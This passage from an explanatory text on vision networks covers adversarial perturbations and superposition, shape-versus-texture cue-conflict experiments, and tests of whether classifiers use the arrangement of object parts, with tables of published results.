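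In one version they chose each target label at random, so the visible object gave almost no information about the label. In the other they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat" and every cat "bird". The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (a reduced version) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
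| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed rule for target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The test photographs contained no perturbations, so anything useful that the second network learned from the perturbations must also occur in unaltered photographs. If the first network's response to the "cat" perturbation had been an accident of its weights, learning to detect that perturbation would not have helped the second network recognise real cats.

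The result is more striking under the fixed rule because the visible objects in the training images consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network that learned from those objects would call every dog in the test a "cat" and get almost everything wrong, but the new network got 43.7% right.

In a 2019 discussion of this work in the journal Distill, Gabriel Goh examined whether the perturbations had added traces of the target class's visible features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that such leakage can explain a small part of the accuracy with random labels. It is less likely to explain the accuracy with the fixed rule, where the original object's visible features favour a wrong answer.

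Preetum Nakkiran showed in the same discussion that some perturbations contain no useful feature. He constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a network trained on them did not learn to label ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that perturbations both with and without useful features exist. In their own tests, the architectures that learned most from a ResNet-50's perturbed images were also fooled most often by its perturbations, as one would expect if the networks shared non-robust features.

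Boundary tilting alone cannot explain the relabelling result. In the example with two inputs, the second input carries no information about the class, so a network trained on perturbations of it would learn nothing useful. Given that result, at least some of the directions in which real networks are sensitive must carry information about the label.

### Fine detail in ordinary images

Evidence that doesn't involve adversarial perturbations also suggests that networks learn statistics that people pay little attention to. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) used Fourier filtering, which separates an image into waves from broad to fine and removes some of them. They made two filtered versions of CIFAR-10 and of a collection of house-number photographs. One version kept the broad waves, and the other removed waves at random. People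 could still recognise the objects in both.

Networks trained on one version of the images often did worse on another, with gaps of up to 28% between test sets. Jo and Bengio take this as evidence that convolutional networks learn surface regularities instead of more abstract concepts. The networks therefore depended on statistics that could change while the object stayed recognisable. But the filtering only had to keep objects recognisable, so it may have removed some visible detail. If that detail was fine texture, the result would fit the local-pattern view equally well.

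### Superposition

In more recent explanations, the small values that add up are activations of the network's internal features rather than pixel values. Superposition, which made the car feature hard to trace, lets a network represent more features than it has units. The features then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe how an adversary could use this. If a perturbation activates feature i by δ_i, and that feature overlaps with a target feature by ε_i, the target's activation changes by

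$$\sum_{i} \delta_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

If 200 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, activating each one by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 to the target's activation. An ordinary image activates few features at once, and their effects partly cancel, so the network normally works well. A perturbation can activate many features in the most harmful combination, and the errors can grow from layer to layer.

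Experiments on small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units tested whether superposition is linked to vulnerability to attack. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack, while adversarial training reduced superposition. However, vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition.

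Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions. They used a second model to reconstruct each network's internal values from a small number of features. The reconstruction was more accurate for the adversarially trained networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, since adversarial training might make the values easier to reconstruct without reducing superposition.

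Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used artificial networks in which they could calculate the best perturbation from the overlaps between features. A standard attack found perturbations that pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. When a network had enough dimensions to keep every class separate, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Perturbations transferred between networks 5% of the time when the inputs were unrelated and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the networks into similar arrangements.

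One experiment used vision transformers trained on photographs, with all information passing through a narrow layer just before the logits. A perturbation that changed "truck" to "car" also lowered the evidence for "horse" and raised it for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps between those labels. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and observed side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Superposition therefore explained much less about these attacks when the layer was wider.

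Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary. In their account, small contributions add up, as in the linear explanation, but the overlaps determine which combinations have the greatest effect. This is also compatible with the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations activate mixtures of features that are useful on ordinary images, so a new network trained on those mixtures can learn something about the real classes.

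### Small values and the striped image

The experiments show that a carefully chosen faint change to an image can change its label, but not that small values produced the school bus label. A faint change could probably alter AlexNet's label for the stripes too, but that would not explain why AlexNet labelled them "school bus".

The bands are also very different from a faint perturbation. Bright yellow and black differ by most of the range of the red and green values, while the perturbation in the worked example changes each value by 0.004. That perturbation also needs the correct sign for each of 150,528 values. A small CPPN has too few adjustable numbers to match so many unrelated signs, and it usually gives neighbouring pixels similar colours.

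The linear example gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the bands move each input by 0.4 above or below its average, and the signs of the weights are unrelated to the bands. The score would typically move by 0.4 × 0.01 × 388, or about 1.6, far less than the lead of about 12.4 calculated earlier for 99.6% confidence. Even a search through several thousand such patterns would probably not find one that produced that lead. The bands could raise the score much further if the weights lined up with them, but then the network would be responding to broad areas of colour or to edges, which people can see.

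Fooling images that look like static fit the view that networks add up many small input values better than CPPN images do, because direct encoding can set each pixel separately. Fine detail may also have contributed to the CPPN images' scores, as a second network's lower confidence in them suggests.

To test whether many faint values together raise the bus logit, one could repaint each band of the striped image in its average colour, which removes the faint differences within the band but keeps the stripes. If the bus logit fell sharply, those differences must have mattered, and if it hardly changed, the visible bands would be enough. One could also add the removed differences to a plain grey image and measure how far they raise the bus logit without any stripes. Adding random noise to the striped image would be a poor test, because if thousands of faint values were already raising the bus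 logit by 6, random changes of the same size would typically alter it by only 0.016.

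## Tests that set texture against shape

Even if networks label images by their visible features, researchers disagree about which features they use. A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's outline and its fur, so you can't tell from a correct label which one the network used. Geirhos and colleagues made images in which the outline and the texture came from different objects, and recorded which one the network's label matched. Their result is only indirect evidence about whether networks recognise overall patterns, because a shape can be a local feature, such as the tip of an ear.

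### Images with the shape of one class and the texture of another

Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing texture. Networks recognised greyscale photographs about as well as people did, but did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on edge drawings. These results could mean networks need texture, or only that a network trained on photographs performs poorly on drawings. Images with conflicting shape and texture cues look more like photographs, so they reduce this problem.

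The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories. The categories were five animals (cats, dogs, birds, bears and elephants), five vehicles (cars, trucks, boats, bicycles and airplanes) and six household objects (chairs, clocks, bottles, knives, ovens and keyboards). They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures were usually close-ups of skin or fur. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so for those they used pictures of many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks they planned to test labelled correctly.

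Style transfer, which builds on the Gram matrices described earlier, can combine two pictures. For example, it can adjust an image's pixels until the image's features match those of a cat photograph position by position and its Gram matrices match those of elephant skin. Gram matrices ignore position, so the result keeps the cat's contours but has the elephant's skin texture. A ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence and the combined image "Indian elephant" with 63.9%.

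The test set had 1,280 images, five for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture categories. The analysis left out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people viewed the full set in sessions of about 47 minutes. In each trial they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, the image for 200, and then a noise pattern for 200 to limit further visual processing of the image. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions were neutral and told them that no answer was right or wrong. For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet labels to the same 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

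They then calculated the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match an image's shape, among those that match either its shape or its texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Deeper, wider and more compact networks also followed texture more often than shape, as did one trained on a different photograph collection.

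Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether a network of the same design could learn to use shape. They gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. After training on these restyled images, a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%. It also ranked the correct label among its top five for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, whereas a standard ResNet-50 did so for only 16.4% of restyled ones. This comparison somewhat favours the network trained on restyled images, because it had started from weights trained on ordinary photographs.

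BagNets, which use only small patches of an image, did badly on the restyled images even when trained on them. The version with 9-pixel patches had a top-5 accuracy of 10.0%, compared with 70.0% for its counterpart on ordinary photographs. The researchers conclude that restyling forces a network to combine information from distant regions. But the version with 33-pixel patches reached 48.9%, nearly a hundred times what guessing would achieve. Restyled photographs evidently retain many useful patterns no wider than 33 pixels, so a network could have a high shape bias and still rely mainly on local shape.

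### Why ImageNet training favours texture

To find the cause of the bias towards texture, Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, with one or the other as the correct answer. On pictures of large letters made up of small ones, where the two tasks are equally hard in principle, both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned it with less data and time. Texture should have been easier to learn if convolution itself favoured it. The bias also remained in a ResNet-50 that replaces convolution with attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different positions. Its shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version.

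How photographs were cropped during training mattered more. Standard training uses random crops that may cover as little as 8% of a photograph, enlarged to full size. Such a crop can show a patch of fur without any of the animal's outline, which makes the fur the more reliable clue. Training on central crops instead raised shape bias from 28.2% to 37.5% for AlexNet and from 19.5% to 28.4% for ResNet-50.

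Distorting colours, blurring and adding noise also helped, and the effects accumulated. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it, and all results are for ResNet-50.

| Training | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
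| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The network became better at naming the shape and less likely to name the texture. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 percentage points, which suggests that texture helps to tell ImageNet's labels apart. Dog breeds are a likely example, since many have similar bodies but different coats. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared a standard network with one whose filters cover a wider area, a change meant to encourage the use of shape. The wider filters raised accuracy on sketches from 54.5% to 57.6% but lowered it on dog breeds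 from 71.5% to 45.0%.

Sawada and colleagues still describe texture bias as inherent to convolutional architecture. The experiments by Hermann and colleagues count against this, as does the 81% shape bias after training on restyled images. Architecture and training objective have some effect, but the same ResNet-50 design can have a shape bias above or below 50% depending on the training images.

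The texture bias also arises late in the network. When an image's shape and texture conflicted, Hermann and colleagues could decode its shape from AlexNet's last convolutional layer 77.9% of the time and its texture 65.6% of the time. Guessing would give 6.25%. The shape information declined in later layers.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object that the conflicting images do not isolate texture. An image with the shape of a boat and the texture of chairs contains colours and recognisable pieces of chair, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to local shape. The original definition of texture, from Geirhos and colleagues, permits this because it requires only that a region's statistics be the same throughout. They note that many bottles side by side meet this definition, although a single bottle does not.

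The style transfer also covers the background, so the texture takes up more of the image than the object's shape does. A network that pools evidence over the whole image will therefore receive more evidence for the texture. A 2019 control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives this objection some support. The networks' texture bias was weaker when texture filled only the object's silhouette and the background was white, although the researchers caution that shape and texture are harder to separate in those images.

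The third objection is that the people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's outline, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of making cues compete. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, choosing most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 labelled them very confidently. Twenty people took part, choosing from written names instead of icons, with an extra "not clear" button.

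To weaken texture, the researchers applied a bilateral filter, which mainly averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. They disrupted shape with the grid shuffles described earlier. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

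| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 93% | 42% | 90% | 96% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
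| ConvMixer | 92% | 44% | 82% | 89% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| Swin (transformer) | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The 6 × 6 shuffle reduced every network's performance the most. It also reduced people's performance the most, but by much less than a standard ResNet-50's. Burgert and colleagues therefore reject the idea that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. The original vision transformer, ViT, did about as well as a ResNet-50 with modern training, so vision transformers are not automatically better at using shape. CLIP, which learned from images and captions, came closest to people.

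Comparing the columns is risky because the treatments differ in strength. On 800 ImageNet photographs, Burgert and colleagues found that a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The smaller loss after smoothing may therefore be partly due to a gentler treatment. They acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them, and that shape, texture and colour cannot be fully separated.

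Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the pieces meet. As a control, the researchers drew the edges of an 8 × 8 grid on intact photographs. The standard ResNet-50 scored 54% on these, compared with 7% on the shuffled photographs, so the edges explain some but not most of the loss. The researchers also warn that networks trained with modern methods may have an advantage, because some of those methods disrupt images in similar ways.

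The scoring rule affected the results too. An answer counted as correct only if the network's total confidence in the category exceeded 0.5. When the researchers accepted its top choice instead, the standard ResNet-50's score after the 6 × 6 shuffle rose from 28% to 36%.

Another difference from the earlier experiments is that the standard ResNet-50 here appears to have been trained on crops covering at least 30% of each photograph, rather than the usual minimum of 8%. Hermann and colleagues found that texture bias falls as the minimum crop size grows, so this network may have relied less on texture than the one tested in 2019.

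### What a ratio hides

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the shape-bias formula as well as the images. A network that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time has a shape bias of 80%. So does a network that names them 80% and 20% of the time, although it recognises both ten times as often. A rise in shape bias can therefore mean that a network has become better at using shape, or only that it has become worse at using texture.

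Adversarial training may raise a network's shape bias without making it better at recognising shape in general. On the images with conflicting shape and texture, a standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22%, while a ResNet-50 trained against large perturbations reached 74%. But when Kim and colleagues tested both networks on images that contained only shape, the adversarially trained network did worse.

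People also have trouble recognising the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in images where the two conflicted. Participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Agreement between participants, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. The strong shape bias that people showed in 2019 may partly reflect their inability to identify some textures.

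Another criticism is that the usual scoring considers only a small set of categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", leaving out "rabbit" turns "cat" into its answer. This can exaggerate how well a network recognises shape or texture. But the restriction made little difference to ResNet-50's shape bias, which was 19% with all 1,000 labels available and 22% with only the small set.

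Kim and colleagues built a collection of 6,000 images, each showing either shape or texture. The shape images are white contours on black, from ten categories with a distinctive form, such as hourglasses. The texture images are rearranged patches from inside objects with a distinctive surface, such as strawberries and cheetahs. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

A network's score for each cue depends on where the correct label comes in its ranking of all the labels:

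$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here N is the number of images and r is the rank of the correct label for image i. A correct label ranked first contributes 1, one ranked second contributes 0.5 and one ranked hundredth contributes 0.01. The texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the texture and shape scores.

Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49 for a standard ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the original conflicting images. The network scored almost equally for shape (0.56) and texture (0.57). The 33-pixel BagNet scored 0.24 for shape and 0.80 for texture, as expected of a network that cannot follow a long contour. AlexNet scored 0.36 for shape and 0.56 for texture.

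The figures of 0.49 and 0.77 are compatible because they measure different things. No image in the new collection contains conflicting shape and texture cues. A score near 0.5 means that ResNet-50 recognises hourglasses from their contours about as well as strawberries from their surface. It could still favour texture when the two cues conflict. The score also depends on which categories the researchers chose. When they repeated the test with less distinctive categories, most of the expected differences between training methods disappeared.

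### Where the critics agree and disagree

Both critiques argue that the texture in conflicting images contains pieces of shape, and that the two cues are not equally strong. They conclude that a standard ResNet-50 depends less on texture than its 22% shape bias suggests. Kim and colleagues add that the shape in these images consists mostly of edges. Across categories, networks' accuracy at recognising that shape correlated with their accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. A high shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a network recognises whole outlines.

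Kim and colleagues disagree with Burgert and colleagues about what should replace the original test. They fault Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture and for still using a ratio. The first criticism has some merit, because the filter left about half the texture in place. The second matters less. The ratio divides each network's accuracy by its own accuracy on intact photographs, which was between 86% and 95% for every network in the table, so dividing by it could do little to obscure a large difference in ability.

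Kim and colleagues also compared how the tests responded to training methods that should encourage networks to use shape, including training on restyled images. They report that Burgert and colleagues' method did not detect the expected shift towards shape, while their own detected it for all four kinds of training. But this comparison assumes that such training makes networks use shape more. If restyled images mainly teach a network to ignore unreliable surfaces, a test that shows no increase in the use of shape could be correct.

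Geirhos and colleagues had anticipated some of these problems, noting in 2019 that many of the conflicting images seemed hard for both people and networks. Geirhos later worked with Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues on *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), a study of models that combine vision with language. They kept the conflicting images but reported accuracy alongside shape bias. They point out that a model could reach a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every image it would otherwise have classified by texture. Reporting both figures answers much of the complaint about ratios, but not the complaint about what the texture contains.

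### Models that combine vision with language

A vision-language model passes the output of an image encoder to a language model, which can then answer questions about the image. Gavrikov and colleagues tested a range of these models from 2023 and 2024 on the conflicting images. They asked each model to choose among the 16 categories, and separately asked for a short description. Among models that could do both tasks, shape bias averaged 61.6% for the multiple-choice question and 63.9% for descriptions. Both averages are well above the shape bias of a standard ResNet-50 (22%) and well below that of people (96%).

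Much of this shape bias comes from the encoder. Many of the models used a version of CLIP as their encoder, and a CLIP model tested alone had a shape bias of about 60%. Adding the language model changed the encoder's shape bias by between −9.5 and +7.4 percentage points. The encoder's output evidently contained information about both shape and texture, but the three models examined more closely usually assigned nearly all the probability to one answer. In one of them, the shape and texture answers were the top two choices for only 17.7% of the images.

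The wording of the question also affected the result. The researchers searched for effective prompts and raised one model's shape bias from 49% to 72% with little effect on its accuracy. People responded similarly in the 2019 experiments, where asking them to ignore shape and name the texture reduced their shape bias from 96% to about 70%. Shape bias therefore depends partly on the task, which is hard to see in an ordinary classifier because its task never changes.

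*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision encoders mostly followed texture on images made from a smaller version of ImageNet to have conflicting shape and texture, while encoders trained with guidance from language shifted markedly towards shape. Chang Ortega and colleagues found that the balance between shape and texture varied considerably from one object category to another, so an average can hide large differences.

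### Whether stripes are texture, shape or colour

None of the 16 categories is a bus, and the definitions in these experiments classify the striped image differently. Geirhos and colleagues count evenly repeated bands that fill an image as texture, because the statistics are the same throughout. Burgert and colleagues also count repetitive patterns as texture, but their filter would treat broad bands more like shape, because it would smooth small differences within each band and largely preserve the edges between yellow and black.

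Kim and colleagues require a texture to repeat within patches of various sizes. In the earlier illustration with 32-pixel bands, a 100-pixel patch would show stripes, but most 9-pixel patches would be plain yellow or plain black. The same image could therefore meet the requirement at one patch size and fail it at another.

Colour is a separate cue from texture and shape. Converting photographs to greyscale lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by only 8%, but that is an average over categories other than school buses. In the colour-swapping test described earlier, few school buses kept their label.

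AlexNet leaned towards texture in all three experiments that included it. Its shape bias was 42.9% in 2019 and 28.2% in the version that Hermann and colleagues trained with random crops, and it scored higher for texture than for shape on the newer images. These results make it more plausible that the bands produced the school bus label without resembling the outline of a bus. They don't show whether AlexNet responded to the repetition, the edges or the colours, because the texture in a conflicting image can include all three.

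Burgert and colleagues found that 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet labels depended more on local shape than on texture, but "zebra", "corn", "spider's web" and "stone wall" were among those that depended on local shape unusually little. Most pieces of a shuffled zebra image still contain stripes. A bus has windows and wheels as well as yellow paint, so photographs may not give the same result for its label.

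Changing the striped image would show which of its features AlexNet responds to. Redrawing the yellow bands in a grey of equal brightness would test colour, widening the bands until only one edge remains would test repetition, and blurring the edges would test contours. If the bus logit stayed high without repetition but fell when the edges were blurred, AlexNet would be responding to local shape, even though the striped image counts as texture under the 2019 definition.

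## Whether the arrangement of parts matters

A network that relies on contours could fit either the local-pattern view or the overall-pattern view, because a contour can be a small part, such as a wheel rim, or the outline of a whole bus. To distinguish between the two views, researchers keep the pieces of an object, change their layout and check whether the network's label changes. A network that responds to the overall pattern should stop recognising the object, while one that pools local evidence should recognise it nearly as well as before.

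Shuffling the squares of a photograph is a rough test of whether the arrangement of parts matters. A standard ResNet-50 performed fairly well with large squares and badly with small ones, but small squares cut up the parts as well as moving them. Other tests do less damage to the parts.

### Silhouettes with their parts moved

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) reports five experiments by Nicholas Baker, Hongjing Lu, Gennady Erlikhman and Philip Kellman on VGG-19 and AlexNet. In the first, they filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five images, the surface for four, and neither for the other 31. Shape had some influence with manufactured objects, as VGG-19 gave the shape's label more confidence than the surface's label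 for 14 of the 20, but it did so for only 3 of the 20 animals.

The next three experiments used photographs of glass figurines, outline drawings and solid black silhouettes, all of which people recognise easily. The table shows how many images had the correct label among a network's top five predictions.

| Images | VGG-19 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| 20 glass figurines | 2 | 0 |
| 40 outline drawings | 2 | 1 |
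| 40 black silhouettes | 20 | 15 |

Neither network's top answer was right for any figurine or outline drawing. The glass may have caused the errors on the figurines, since many of the wrong answers were glass or metal kitchenware. VGG-19 had "envelope" among its top five answers for 19 of the 40 outline drawings, which are black lines on white.

The networks did best on the silhouettes, with accuracy similar to what Kubilius and colleagues had measured. A black silhouette has no surface detail, so VGG-19 must have used contours to recognise half of them. But when the researchers kept the outlines and changed the colours, the number of correct answers fell from 20 to 7 for white shapes on black and to 9 for red shapes on white.

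VGG-19's errors suggested that it relied on small stretches of contour. For a simplified bear drawn mostly with straight lines, its top five labels included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but look nothing like a bear. The researchers proposed that networks detect local features, such as the claw of a hammer, and ignore how they fit together. This could also explain why shape helped more with manufactured objects, since a tool often has one distinctive part, while many animals have similar parts in different proportions.

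The fifth experiment tested this idea on six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. When the researchers rearranged the parts, VGG-19 still had the correct label in its top five for five silhouettes, and for the shirt it gave "sweatshirt". People who saw the rearranged silhouettes for one second recognised only 28%. The researchers then restored the original layout and gave the outlines saw-toothed edges. People recognised 92% of these, but VGG-19 did not have the correct label in its top five for any of them.

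Rearranging the parts divided the network's average confidence in the correct label by 2.26, while the jagged edges divided it by 58.73. For a label that starts at 10%, these changes are equivalent to lowering its logit by about 0.9 and 4.2, respectively, with the other logits unchanged.

The researchers concluded that such networks have no access to global shape, but six silhouettes are too few to establish that. The jagged edges also added new visual evidence. VGG-19 often labelled the jagged silhouettes as curly-haired dogs such as poodles, so it may have treated the edges as fur. If so, this evidence could have outweighed any information the network had about the outline.

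### Circles made of corners

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Local features and global shape information in object classification*, tested whether new training could teach a network to use overall shape. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, replaced its 1,000 labels with "circle" and "square", and retrained it on outlines of both. In one version they changed only the last layer's weights, so the network had to use features it had already learned. In the other they let all the weights change. The first version mislabelled 1.7% of new outlines, and the second mislabelled 1.0%.

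The researchers then made eight figures whose pieces conflicted with their overall shape. They built squares from half-circles and circles from corners. Both versions labelled six of the eight by their pieces. The exceptions were the two smaller circles, whose corners were very small.

In AlexNet's training images only squares had corners, so it could tell them from circles without learning overall shape. The researchers therefore retrained it on circles and squares made of plain lines, squiggles, clouds or stars, so that the type of piece no longer indicated the shape. AlexNet then labelled six of the eight conflicting figures by their overall shape, and VGG-19 labelled four that way.

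That looked like progress towards using overall shape, so the researchers checked AlexNet in three further ways:

- They took the four figures whose labels had switched and broke them into disconnected fragments. AlexNet gave all four the same labels as before, and neither its confidence nor its logits differed reliably.
- They built a circle from fewer, larger corners. AlexNet labelled it "square" with 84.6% confidence.
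- They arranged short lines in circles and squares but turned each line at random. AlexNet got 1,350 of 1,369 circles right but only 59 of 1,369 squares, which means it called nearly everything a circle.

Baker and colleagues conclude that AlexNet had learned to rely on coarser filters, which blur small corners into a curve, without detecting how the curves fit together. The network gave almost the same answers with its features frozen as without, so ImageNet training had probably already produced these coarse filters. The fragments still contained fairly long curved or straight stretches, and the test shows that these were enough to produce the label. Four figures are too few to rule out any effect of the whole figure.

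They also retrained a ResNet-50 that had learned from the restyled photographs described earlier. Apart from squares, rectangles and right triangles, it labelled almost everything as a circle, including a rectangle with extra corners. The researchers found no evidence that it used overall shape, but its answers are little help in working out what it had learned, because it gave the same one so often.

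### Animals put back together wrongly

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, used a milder change that left each half of an animal intact. They cut silhouettes of animals across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. The researchers called the results "Frankensteins" (York University, *Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing*, 2022). People were worse at recognising these animals than the originals, but convolutional networks were not. Changing the networks' training and architecture to make them more like the brain did not make them sensitive to the arrangement of the parts.

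Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetrical silhouette changes nothing, and that solid black shapes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. Forced choice is also a problem, because a bear with its legs the wrong way round is still more like a bear than like any other animal on the list. A network could therefore detect that the layout is wrong and still answer "bear".

### Sixteen patches that make two animals

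The 16-patch test by Doshi and colleagues, introduced earlier, avoids this problem because the new arrangement shows a different animal. To make a pair, such as a wolf and an elephant, the researchers used a diffusion model:

1. They started with random noise and chose an order in which to rearrange its 16 squares.
2. The model estimated what noise to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf.
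3. They rearranged the squares, had the model estimate what to remove to make the new picture look more like an elephant, and put that estimate back in the original order.
4. They combined the two estimates, removed a little noise and repeated the process until the picture was clean.

The prompts specified a painting of the animal in a simple black paint texture on a grey background, so that neither colour nor fur would identify it. The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine animals: bears, bunnies, cats, elephants, frogs, lizards, tigers, turtles and wolves. For networks with ImageNet labels, the researchers considered only the labels for these nine animals and took the animal with the highest logit as the answer. A network must name both animals in a pair to score, because one that only counts patches would give both images the same label. If it answered "wolf" for both the wolf and the elephant,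 it would be right about half the images and still score 0. Guessing would score about 1.2%.

| Network | Trained on | Pairs with both animals right |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | ImageNet labels | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | ImageNet labels | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | ImageNet labels | 23.6% |
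| DINOv2-B/14 (transformer) | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Images with captions | 77.8% |

With 72 pairs, each pair is worth 1.4 percentage points, so only three pairs separate the best BagNet from the worst. But when the researchers repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, the 86 models' scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the original ones. The best models also came close to the score of people who saw each image for three-quarters of a second.

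ResNet-50's score counts against both extreme positions. It got 12 of the 72 pairs right, which a network that ignored arrangement entirely could not do, but it failed on the other 60. Its successes need not reflect the layout of a whole animal, because rearranging the patches also changes what lies on either side of each seam, and a network could learn from the seams alone. The low BagNet scores suggest that patterns up to 33 pixels wide are not enough for this. But the patches are 64 pixels wide, so a network that used patterns 100 pixels wide could compare neighbouring patches without taking in the whole animal.

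The supervised ViT-B/16 and SigLIP score 54 points apart despite similar ImageNet accuracies (76.35% and 74.96%), so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network uses arrangement. The comparison does not isolate the effect of captions, because the models were also trained on different images. SigLIP's training data probably included many more paintings, which may have helped it with painted animals. The researchers acknowledge that the paint texture could be unfamiliar to some networks, but they found even low-scoring models could recognise single images from the pairs.

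### Why a stronger shape bias barely helps

Doshi and colleagues examined three ways of increasing a network's shape bias, its preference for shape over texture: training on restyled photographs, adversarial training, and letting only the most active units in each layer pass on their values. All three raised shape bias considerably, but they improved results on the rearranged patches only modestly or not at all.

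Shape bias can rise without any change in how a network handles layout. A network that starts to rely on the tips of ears instead of fur will match the shape more often in images with conflicting cues. In the patch test, both images contain the same ear tips, so this change doesn't help the network tell them apart. To limit gains that come only from getting worse at texture, the researchers used a stricter measure of shape bias that includes how often the network names the shape correctly. The two tests still gave different results.

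They also raised the measured shape bias without changing the networks. When they removed the conflicting texture from the background of the test images and left it only inside the object, the shape bias of ordinary networks rose about as much as it would have from training on restyled photographs. Attribution maps for a ResNet-50 trained on such photographs still highlighted small, textured fragments. Across all 86 models, shape bias and the patch score had a correlation of 0.64, so either one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

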